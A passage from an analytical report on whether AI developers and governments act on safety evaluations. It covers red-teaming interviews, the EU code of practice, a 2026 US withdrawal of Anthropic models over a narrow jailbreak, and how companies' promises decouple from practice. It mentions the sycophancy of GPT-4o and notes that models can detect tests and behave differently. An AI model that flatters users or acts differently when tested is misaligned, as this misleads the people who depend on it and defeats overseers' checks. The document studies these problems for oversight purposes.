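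They propose telling learning from drift by checking whether a company changes its safety policies after new evidence about risk or loosens them after moves by competitors. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and gave both reasons, which shows how hard this test would be to apply. A long series of revisions from several companies might be more informative than any single revision.

The GPT-4o update fits the theory only in part. OpenAI was under production pressure, and anyone who wanted to stop the launch had to make the case against it. The closest thing to normalised deviance was the use of GG, an earlier version that already flattered people too much, as the standard to return to. But the testers' warning did reach the people who decided, and OpenAI rolled back the update within days once users complained.

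The analogy has other weaknesses. An engineer can remove an O-ring and measure the damage, but it is often unclear whether a chatbot's odd answer is a warning. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that people in AI safety know far more about this kind of failure than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator did at a comparable stage, but doubt that awareness is enough. A company can also withdraw a faulty chatbot update in a day, which makes small mistakes less harmful and easier to learn from.

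The comparison is most useful as a caution against relying on past success. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker, although the version in the new aircraft differed in important ways. A developer that cites a year of trouble-free use of its last model is making a similar argument, which gets weaker the more the new model can do.

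### Findings that arrive late or lead nowhere

Barkett and colleagues had little direct evidence about what happens to a finding inside an AI company, but two interview studies offer some. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 formed the main study. Of those 15 interviewees, six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, two worked for outside red-teaming firms, two worked on government projects, and five were university researchers.

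Red teaming usually began after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding meant expensive rework. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to save trouble later. Another tester's team found a way to pause the sensors of a weather prediction system and generated fake disaster warnings. Managers at first liked the warnings and considered using them for publicity. Later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, even though the defenders could not fix the flaw.

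The testers often had little standing. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her firm aimed to be the second-least compliant on AI safety because it expected regulators to go after the worst offender.

These are the testers' accounts, and the managers involved might have described the events differently. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience. As with the interviews about benchmarks, the sample is too small to show how often managers suppress findings, and it may not represent companies that build the most advanced models.

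In other organisations, people accept the result but don't know how to act on it. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025 about how they evaluated products based on language models. The interviewees worked in fields such as healthcare, law and education, for employers ranging from tiny start-ups to very large companies, and most built on models that other companies had trained. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning their results into improvements.

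Teams often couldn't trace the cause of a poor answer. It may come from the instructions to the model, its settings, the documents the system retrieved or the model itself, and a score of 4.6 out of ten doesn't show which. One team tested a chatbot with a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team believed her but couldn't tell from her reaction what to change.

Another participant said her colleagues had agreed to measure "groundedness", or whether answers were based on the customer's documents, mainly because it was the measure they objected to least. When she asked what they would do if the score was 0.5, the engineers would only promise to watch for trends. When she asked whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product, nobody answered. Another interviewee said that when problems were found late in development, the decision was to go live and deal with them afterwards.

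Van der Maden and colleagues relied on what people said they did. They recruited through professional networks and conferences, which probably attracted people who already cared about evaluation, and teams that had given up on it may be worse off. Their participants also had less access to the model than a developer's own staff, who can change its training. But even OpenAI could only say that several changes to GPT-4o, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the sycophancy.

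These problems have different remedies. A tester whose boss wants the defenders to win needs access to somebody more powerful than the boss. A team that can't find the cause of a bad score needs a better way to diagnose it. Van der Maden and colleagues suggest planning for likely failures from the start, keeping a log, and changing one thing at a time. One participant's team had linked every test to a specific product requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had missed.

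### Giving an objection some weight

Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies put safety objections in writing, answer them in writing, and pass them to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to launch. They don't test this recommendation, and the evidence for any particular procedure comes more from past failures than from trials.

A written objection would have helped at OpenAI by forcing somebody to turn "it feels off" into a claim others could check, such as "it praises bad business plans, and here are ten examples". Whoever replied would have had to explain in writing how the A/B results answered that claim, and the results didn't answer it. A company that keeps old objections can also work out how often its testers are right. The procedure takes little time, but staff may hesitate to write down a worry that could later appear in a lawsuit, and managers may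 learn to send stock replies. Writing down a concern isn't enough by itself, because NASA's engineers had documented the O-ring erosion for years.

The next safeguard is a named person who can block a release. The accidents suggest that this person must not report to whoever is responsible for the schedule. NASA's safety engineers were part of the management chain under pressure to launch, and FAA managers overruled their engineers' concerns about the 737 MAX. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety roles and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually find fault. However, curmudgeons raise more false alarms, and a company can get round this safeguard by appointing someone agreeable.

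A threshold set before the test, as in a safety framework, would have settled the question about the groundedness score, but thresholds can be set only for problems that somebody has foreseen. OpenAI had no rule about sycophancy scores because it wasn't measuring sycophancy. It could have covered the case with a more general rule, such as delaying a launch by a week if two expert testers object, so that somebody can build a test for their concern.

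All of these procedures will delay some perfectly good releases. Suppose a company makes 20 updates a year, of which two have a serious fault, and each tester independently objects to 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. On average, a year would go like this:

| Who can hold back an update | Faulty updates held back (of 2) | Sound updates held back (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| A single tester | 1.6 | 3.6 |
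| Any one of three testers | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Any two of three testers | 1.8 | 1.9 |

A single tester's objections would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Acting on all of them would cause 5.2 delays for every 1.6 faults caught, which would still be worthwhile if a faulty release did more than 3.25 times as much damage as a delay. Requiring two of three testers to object before blocking an update catches more faults and causes fewer delays. Letting any one of the three block an update catches about 0.2 more faulty updates a year than requiring two, but causes about seven more delays. That makes sense only if a faulty release is at least 37 times as bad as a delay, which is unlikely if the fault makes a chatbot slightly irritating but easy to believe if the model could help someone build a weapon.

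Asking three people for their judgement helps much less if they have already discussed their views with each other. A vote also works badly when only one person understands the danger. The Thiokol engineers who worried about Challenger's O-rings could have lost a vote to colleagues who knew much less about seals. A specialist with that kind of concern should be able to delay a launch alone, at least until somebody has tested the specific failure they fear.

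## Getting a result accepted by governments

A company can hold back a model because one specialist is worried, but a government usually needs a legal power to do so and may have to defend its decision in court. A test result is therefore more useful to officials if it addresses a criterion set out in law. The European Union has published what it expects of AI evaluations, while the United States has kept most of its expectations secret. In June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter forcing it to withdraw two models. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the danger.

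### What the European code asks for

The EU's AI Act requires evaluations to cover systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread across society. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how a company can do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it obeys the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

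That chapter names four dangers that companies must always assess: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evaluations must be at least state of the art and rigorous enough for others to reproduce. Testers must try hard to draw out everything the model can do, and also explore it without a fixed script in case it does something unexpected.

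The code sets no pass mark and requires no particular benchmark. European officials therefore don't have to rewrite it whenever models saturate a test, but each company decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

Companies must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable because few groups can test the most advanced models, but a company that wants to avoid outside evaluators has some room to set the qualifications high.

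The code also covers company culture. Signs of a healthy culture include leaders who take risk seriously, staff who can challenge decisions, and incentives that don't reward excessive risk-taking. A company might show this with an anonymous survey asking whether employees feel able to raise concerns. The Chinese red teamer whose boss hinted that he should let the defenders win could have reported it in such a survey. But officials can check that a survey took place much more easily than they can check whether anyone acted on it, so this is the part of the code that a company could most easily reduce to a formality.

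The Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under its timetable, the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by demanding documents, testing a model itself, or fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### New names and new tests

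Governments also run tests, and what they test for changes with their politics. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies with a clear safety remit and no regulatory powers. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Some critics already thought the institutes focused too much on one kind of safety and neglected fairness, bias or national competitiveness.

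In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It kept the work on weapons and cyberattacks, added a team on criminal misuse, and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June the US Department of Commerce turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which it called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In a plan published that July, the White House called for evaluations to ensure that advanced AI protected free speech and American values.

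CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, shows how politics can affect what an institute measures. Besides ability and security, CAISI measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. That is a legitimate thing to measure, but an institute under different political leadership might instead have tested whether the models gave women worse salary advice.

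Both institutes kept testing whether AI models can help with hacking and biological weapons, so their work changed less than their new names suggest. Evaluators who study cyberattacks could have worked with either government before and after 2025, but those who study bias lost an important customer in Britain at a time when developers were also reporting less about bias.

### The American order of June 2026

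In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Trump administration had promised not to interfere with the AI industry, but on 2 June the president signed an order on advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to create classified benchmarks for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

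Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore end at the first limited release outside the company, which may come well before the public release. The order also states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing.

An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and had been testing companies' models before release for almost two years, so the government's own AI evaluation specialists advise on the process while the NSA makes the decision.

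### How two models disappeared and came back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export control law that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everybody.

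Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, complained that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company later traced the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon. Almost everything publicly known about the test evidence comes from Anthropic, mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

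| Evidence | Who produced it | Result, as Anthropic describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming before launch | Anthropic, the US government, the British institute and private firms | Thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities |
| Report after launch | Amazon | A way of prompting Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw |
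| Comparison with other models | Anthropic | Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested could write the same code |
| Tests of the old and new safeguards | CAISI | Its researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong |

The comparison is the most important of these results. If a small, cheap model can do what the jailbroken model did, the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself while it was losing sales, and the comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. The government may have feared that the same jailbreak would work on harder targets, where weaker models would be no help. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but the government may have known something that Anthropic didn't.

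Anthropic disputed that the finding justified a withdrawal, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The settlement ended the dispute without the two sides agreeing on how dangerous the jailbreak was, a kind of outcome Cyert and March described.

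A 99% block rate also offers limited protection against repeated attempts. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic's stronger argument is that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it monitors for people who keep trying.

So one finding after the launch outweighed thousands of hours of testing before it, some of it by the government. That is defensible in principle because, as Anthropic had said at the launch, failing to find a universal jailbreak does not show that there are no narrow ones. But nobody had agreed how serious a narrow jailbreak must be before a model is withdrawn. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" for this reason. The NSA's classified threshold was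 unlikely to have settled the question, because the deadline for creating it was still seven weeks away.

The legal basis was weak too. An essay for the Harvard Law Review argues that export control law fits poorly, partly because the same administration had scrapped the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Just Security notes that the June order invoked no existing law that would allow compulsory review.

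### Voluntary in name?

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. Twelve days later the administration reportedly approved a wider launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, treats these events and the export controls as a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The Center is a liberal think tank that opposes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which has different politics, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

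Two cases in one month barely amount to a system, and OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway. But a company that has just seen a rival lose its best product overnight has reason to take the next request seriously, even without a formal rule. The news site PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's dealings with the Defense Department, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether its decision was about safety or a grudge. A published threshold would have helped the government as much as the company, because officials could have pointed to the figure, as the Army Corps of Engineers learned to do when critics accused it of favouritism.

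Much of the system is still secret. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority behind the framework. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the official index, which includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July. For that document, the government claimed exemptions covering classified information, information that other laws protect, and internal or legally privileged documents.

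There is a good case for hiding the benchmark questions, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen and a list of the hardest hacking tasks might help attackers. There seems to be much less reason to keep the public from knowing who takes part, how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge the outcome. Even Anthropic, which the system has hurt most, wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

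### Evaluations dressed as standards

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) treat the word "standards" in CAISI's name as significant. They use an official American definition, under which a standard is an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts in the subject and usually approved by a recognised professional body. An ordinary AI benchmark is technical, but nobody has to agree to it and its designers may know little about the subject. Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies and governments talk about evaluations as if they were standards, and that this moves authority from regulators and experts in fields such as civil rights or consumer protection to people who build AI, some of whom also sell it.

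In response to the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily someone could find them. These criteria are sensible, and such a scale would have been useful on 12 June. But the first drafters all have products to protect, and the hospitals and banks that would suffer the attacks aren't among the partners Anthropic names. A regulator that adopted the scale as it stands would be adopting the industry's view of which jailbreaks are serious.

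The NSA's benchmarks have nearly the opposite problem. The people who wrote them presumably know a great deal about hacking, but only a small group can read the benchmarks, so nobody else can agree to them.

Abdu and Jacobs go too far in treating companies' statements about safety tests as mainly marketing. A marketing exercise wouldn't have led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Their evidence is mainly how people talk about evaluations, which can show that comparing a test to a standard gives it authority, but not that the test is bad. A proper standard also takes time to negotiate, and leading models change every few months. A regulator that waited for a standard might have nothing to use in the meantime, so it may have to rely provisionally on a company's test, while being open about who wrote it.

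### When the test changes the thing it measures

In an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue that a test will stop working once it is used to govern AI, because developers learn what the evaluators look for. Their models then get better at the test without necessarily getting safer. The essay gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and made the car run more cleanly during it. An AI model can also detect that it is being tested, and may behave differently without any engineer having planned it.

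They think building a better benchmark each time is necessary but leaves regulators always catching up. They want regulators to use several measures that constrain one another, and to give every major evaluation framework a sunset clause, so that it expires unless someone shows it still works. They also want regulators to learn from a test's decline. If scores jump suddenly, or improve while results in real use don't, the regulator should ask why it trusted the test in the first place.

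A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test. A model usually improves at a test because people at the company train it again, often on data that includes the answers. Regulators can make rules about this retraining, for instance by requiring a company to disclose when it has trained on a test.

Tests do become less useful over time, and this can happen faster than a fixed review schedule allows for. The successor to SWE-bench Verified went from hard to mostly solved in eight months, so an annual review could have missed most of its useful life. A sunset clause would work better if it also retired a test once models reached a set score. The clause should also state what applies if a test expires with no replacement. The safest default is to require the stronger safeguards, as it is when a test is inconclusive.

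Volkswagen's cheating on laboratory emissions tests came to light after researchers measured its cars on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to check what a model does after release. A regulator that relies only on tests before release could miss similar cheating. However, the essay cites a March 2026 report by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that monitoring after release was still underdeveloped.

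### Laws that already require evaluation

Governments might be able to require some AI evaluation without new laws. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly bought an AI system under a contract forbidding any "test or review" of it. The clause was dropped after last-minute negotiations. A US federal agency could not properly have signed such a contract for an important use, because the White House budget office requires agencies to keep measuring how their AI performs and to make sure their contracts allow it.

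Older laws on agency performance, evidence for policy and procurement treat evaluation as a continuing duty of whoever spends public money, whereas AI developers tend to treat it as something to finish before launch. Ho and colleagues would use those laws to justify pilots, randomised trials and regular checks of AI systems in use.

Recent history gives their argument some support. The Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with a single "high-impact" category, but kept most of the duties. Agencies still have to test a system in realistic conditions before using it, write an assessment of its costs and benefits, have someone independent within the agency review the assessment, and monitor the system afterwards. These duties have outlasted the American institute's name, although they are set out in a budget office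 memo, which a president can also rescind.

These duties apply only to the AI that agencies buy and use. Federal agencies reported about 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than a tenth of which affected people's rights or safety. The duties don't give anyone the power to stop a company from releasing a model to the public. Still, a government is a large customer, and a developer that has to produce evidence for it can show that evidence to other buyers.

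Ho and colleagues acknowledge that independence and money are the main difficulties. The reviewer works for the agency that wants the system and may depend on the goodwill of the managers who chose it.

### The Finnish tool that nobody stopped

A public body can also continue with a system that repeatedly falls short in testing. *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) describes one such case in Finland, based on nearly 18 months of fieldwork. The tool, which used a large language model, was meant to help staff who handle welfare claims navigate scattered and constantly changing guidance. It never became accurate, precise or consistent enough to do what its makers had promised, but the project moved from one round of testing to the next.

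*Generative AI projects persist in public administration*, from the University of Eastern Finland, identifies nine justifications for continuing such projects. Five were about the tool: it would be efficient, save money, make work less tiring for staff and treat citizens more fairly, and people wanted it. The other four were about how to innovate. They presented speed, boldness and experimentation as good, and setbacks as a normal part of learning.

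The most persuasive combination of benefits was efficiency, staff well-being and fairness to citizens, because it offered something to managers, employees and the public. People associated all three benefits with the tool they imagined, so a poor test result for the tool they had did not count as evidence against those benefits.

The team also came to blame the failures on the way staff wrote their questions, their lack of training and the format of the documents, rather than on the tool. Some of this may have been true, since search tools work better with tidy documents. But nobody knew exactly why the tool failed, so they couldn't say which result would be bad enough to end the project. The team also expected newer language models to solve the problem, and was wrong several times.

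This study covers one project in one country, and it examined how people justified the project rather than whether it was worth the money. A team that kept going until a much better model arrived might have been right to do so. Still, the case shows that a duty to evaluate, even when people fulfil it, isn't enough to make an organisation stop. The claims specialists were best placed to judge whether the answers were usable, but the innovation team had more say over how to interpret the results.

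### What a regulator needs from an evaluator

The June dispute suggests that a report a government might act on should first compare the model with what is already available. It is alarming to read that Fable 5 found a set of flaws, but probably not if several weaker models found them too. Officials should learn this from the evaluator, not from the company whose model they are about to ban. The evaluator should state what a person could do with the model that they couldn't do with the tools they already have.

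Officials also need to know how widely the result applies. If a tester tries a jailbreak on one randomly chosen program and it works, the share of programs it works on could, at 95% confidence, be anywhere from 5% to 100%. If the tester tries 20 programs and it works on two, the true share is probably below about 28%. A regulator might warn the developer if two of the 20 attempts succeed and withdraw the model if 18 do, but a single attempt doesn't provide enough evidence to choose between those responses.

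Somebody else must be able to repeat the test. To do that, they need to know the exact version of the model, which safeguards were switched on, the prompts, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success. The evaluator can give dangerous prompts to the regulator in confidence and leave them out of the public summary. The report should also disclose who paid for the work and what the developer could remove. A government's own testers should do the same. Anthropic has promised them staff and a large amount of computing power, which will improve their tests, but they should disclose this support when they publish.

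The result needs an expiry date or a list of changes that would make it out of date. Anthropic altered Fable 5's safeguards within three weeks, so a report on the June version would have been partly obsolete by July.

Governments have to supply the legal power to act and decide how much risk the public should bear. Before starting, an evaluator can ask the regulator which results would lead to a ban, a warning or no action. European officials can answer by pointing to a published code and the company's own criteria for acceptable risk. American officials may reply that the answer is classified. If they do, the evaluator should at least record the question and the date.

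## Checking whether an organisation acts on its evaluations

Regulators, customers and journalists who accept an evaluation still have to find out whether the company acted on it. They usually can't sit in on release meetings, but they can compare the company's promises with its dated actions. Researchers who study organisations have found two quite different ways in which promises fail.

### Two kinds of gap

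Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to adopt policies for appearance without changing their daily work to match. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), call this policy–practice decoupling. OpenAI may be an example. In mid-2023 it pledged 20% of its computing power to a "superalignment" team meant to prevent AI from disempowering or wiping out humanity. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1 to 2%.

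Bromley and Powell argue that a different gap, means–ends decoupling, is more common and does more damage. Here an organisation carries out its policy faithfully, but the policy doesn't serve its purpose. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, runs the test on time and publishes every score. If the test consists of textbook questions that all recent models answer correctly, the developer has kept its promise and would pass an audit that checked only for compliance, but it has learned almost nothing about whether an amateur could make a weapon with a model's help.

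*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) summarises why this gap has become more common. Outsiders now demand more transparency, so a company that ignores its own policy looks dishonest and has good reason to carry it out. It is much harder to see whether the policy works. Bromley and Powell expect the problem mainly where results are hard to measure and where some employees champion a cause from outside the organisation. Both conditions hold for AI safety.

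They also expect organisations in this position to grow more complicated, divert resources from their main goals, and reform themselves perpetually. Anthropic went from version 2.0 of its safety policy to version 3.4 in 21 months, which could reflect either perpetual reform or quick learning. Telling the two apart requires reading the reasons for the revisions.

### Why organisations collect results they don't use

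A test is worth running only if some possible result would change what somebody does. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that information that could not change anyone's actions is formally valueless.

Suppose one model in ten has a fault that would do 40 million dollars of damage, and holding back any model costs 10 million. Without a test, the company does best to release every model, at an average loss of 4 million. Now suppose a test flags 90% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones. That is 18% of all models, and another 1% are faulty but slip through. If the company holds back every flagged model, its average loss is

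(0.18 × 10) + (0.01 × 40) = 2.2 million dollars.

The test is therefore worth up to 1.8 million dollars per model. If the company releases the flagged models anyway, the test has no value for the release decision, however accurate it is.

In 1981 Martha Feldman and James March asked why organisations collect so much information that they never use. They observed that people "ask for reports and do not read them", and often act before the information they requested arrives. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) explains the reasons they gave. Some are mundane, such as overload and irrelevance, and others come from incentives. The people who gather information are rarely the people who use it, and they may care more about volume than relevance. Managers know that others will scrutinise their decisions later, so they collect more than they need to try to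 anticipate everything. People also distort information to win arguments, and their opponents respond by producing more, until decision makers stop believing any of it.

Feldman and March emphasise symbolism most. Collecting information signals that a manager makes decisions properly, and collecting a lot of it makes the decision look more credible. By this reasoning, a long system card is poor evidence that anybody consulted the results before launch.

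Organisations can be rewarded for asking questions even when they ignore the answers. Social Science Space (2021) describes surveys of top managers at 181 companies that had announced programmes to gather ideas on strategy from below the executive level. A large majority had chosen a strategy before asking for the ideas. Financial analysts still tended to rate companies more favourably after hearing about the programmes. The analysts may have liked these companies for other reasons, but they evidently didn't penalise them for deciding first.

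Unused information isn't always a sign of decoupling. Feldman and March also described information that organisations collect to watch for problems, which affects a decision only when something needs correcting. A company that changes its plans after one safety test in fifty may therefore be using all fifty properly. What happened after the bad results is more informative than the share of all results that changed anything.

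### What ethics workers described in 2023

Ali and colleagues published their study a few months before Anthropic issued the first safety framework. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies with 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Most interviewees found their colleagues friendly and willing in principle. But product managers controlled the time and money, and they often consulted the ethics staff only after a model was trained and the launch was close.

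Metrics were a large part of the difficulty. Companies made decisions based on a few "North Star" figures, such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions depended on them. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that it would lose more money without a safeguard than with one. He never saw evidence that strong. When other ethics workers gave engineers a tool for measuring fairness, the engineers asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

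Reorganisations undid much of what ethics workers achieved. Few of them had the authority to insist on changes, so they relied on people they knew, and those people kept changing roles. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried.

The work was also risky for the people doing it. One interviewee left the company where he had started the ethics programme because he expected to find a serious problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Several interviewees said that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds felt more obliged to speak up and suffered more when they did.

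The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice. Those who talked may have been unusually unhappy, or the agreements may have kept the unhappiest people from talking. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers at large companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but the product managers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

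Research from 2025 supports part of this account. The red teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed in China also tended to join projects late and have little standing. But Van der Maden and colleagues found that teams often believed a bad result and wanted to fix the product but couldn't find the cause. The lack of authority that Ali and colleagues emphasise therefore explains only some of the cases where nobody acts on a result. Formal powers have also grown since 2023, at least at the largest developers, where a failed safety test can now block a launch.

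The personal risk of objecting to a launch has not obviously fallen. KFGO relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees wondering whether to object to a launch will probably remember that she was fired after she objected to one.

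### Five questions for an outsider

An outsider can get a long way with public documents by asking these questions in order:

| Question | Where to look | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company write the decision rule before it saw the result? | The dated version of the safety framework in force when testing began | The rule first appears alongside the result, or depends on a word such as "significant" that nobody has defined |
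| Who could block the release? | The framework's section on governance, and the system card | No named post, or a post that reports to whoever is responsible for the launch date |
| Has a result ever delayed, limited or changed a release? | Earlier system cards and launch announcements | Many launches and no example, or only examples that cost the company nothing |
| What happened to objections? | Outside evaluators' reviews, and the company's written replies | Unanimous agreement, or an objection that disappears between the draft and the final version |
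| Does the company date and explain its policy changes? | A public log of changes, with the old versions attached | A missing old version, or a looser rule that takes effect just as a model needs it |

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to identify the decision and set the threshold before they design the test. The threshold should be clear enough that experts looking at the result can agree on whether the model has crossed it. This advice comes from practitioners at the company Pattern Labs, who haven't tested it in an experiment, but the reasoning is sound, because people who argue about a threshold in advance don't yet know which answer would suit them.

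A company can easily name an officer who could block a release, so an actual delay is stronger evidence that it acts on its evaluations. An outsider also has to consider how many delays to expect. If one model in five has a problem that deserves a delay, a company that acts on its tests would get through 12 launches without a delay only about 7% of the time (0.8¹²), so a record with no delays would be suspicious. If one model in 20 has such a problem, the figure is 54%, and an outsider could infer very little from the same record.

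Internal objections are the hardest part to trace because companies seldom publish them. An outsider may have to rely on reviewers such as METR or on former employees.

Good answers to all five questions are evidence that a company carries out its policy, but much weaker evidence that the policy achieves its purpose, because a company can follow a useless policy on time and document every change to it. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a study of corporate social responsibility, makes the same point about companies' social programmes, and urges researchers to study what the programmes do for society and the environment as well as whether companies carry them out. For an AI developer, that means comparing the policy's purpose with what happened after release. If the policy exists to prevent hacking, somebody has to count the attacks in which people used the model.

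### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good case to check, because the decision was unusual and the company explained it at length. It gave the model to a small number of partners to use in defending against cyberattacks, and kept it off general sale. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the system card was 244 pages long and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

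No written rule required the restriction. Anthropic says in the system card that its decision "does not stem from" its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, the company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model itself, and automated research, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe remained low. Anthropic limited the release because the model could, without human help, discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

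The answer to the third question is therefore good. At least on Anthropic's own account, people with authority believed an evaluation result and gave up sales because of it. The company had also taken a new precaution before letting staff use an early version widely, spending 24 hours testing whether the model might damage internal systems. One day isn't long, but the company at least didn't wait until the launch to review the model.

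In June, Anthropic had a safer version to sell to the public but still offered Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners, as *Behold Mythos!* describes. This makes it less likely that the April restriction was only a way to advertise a model as "too dangerous to sell". But the policy hadn't required that restriction, so it contained no condition for ending it, and outsiders had nothing to check the June release against.

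Anthropic is less clear about who could block the release. Under its policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on how a new model changes the company's assessment of risk. A separate decision kept the model off the market, and Anthropic writes only that "we decided", without saying who made it.

Anthropic's account of the process mentions internal feedback but not who disagreed or how anyone replied. The company is more open about doubts it shares. It reports that late in testing, staff discovered oversights that could have led them to underestimate the model. It also says it was less confident than for any earlier model that AI wasn't dramatically speeding up its research. Readers can't tell whether any of these admissions began as one employee's objection.

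Anthropic explained its policy changes openly, but one explanation is awkward. The policy sets a threshold for models that give "significant help" to expert teams trying to make new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Claude Mythos Preview and many other models already meet this threshold because they make people generally more productive. It took the threshold to mean something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, judged that Mythos Preview fell short, and said it would probably reword the policy. This interpretation is sensible, but Anthropic published it together with the result it applied to, which is the warning sign for the first question.

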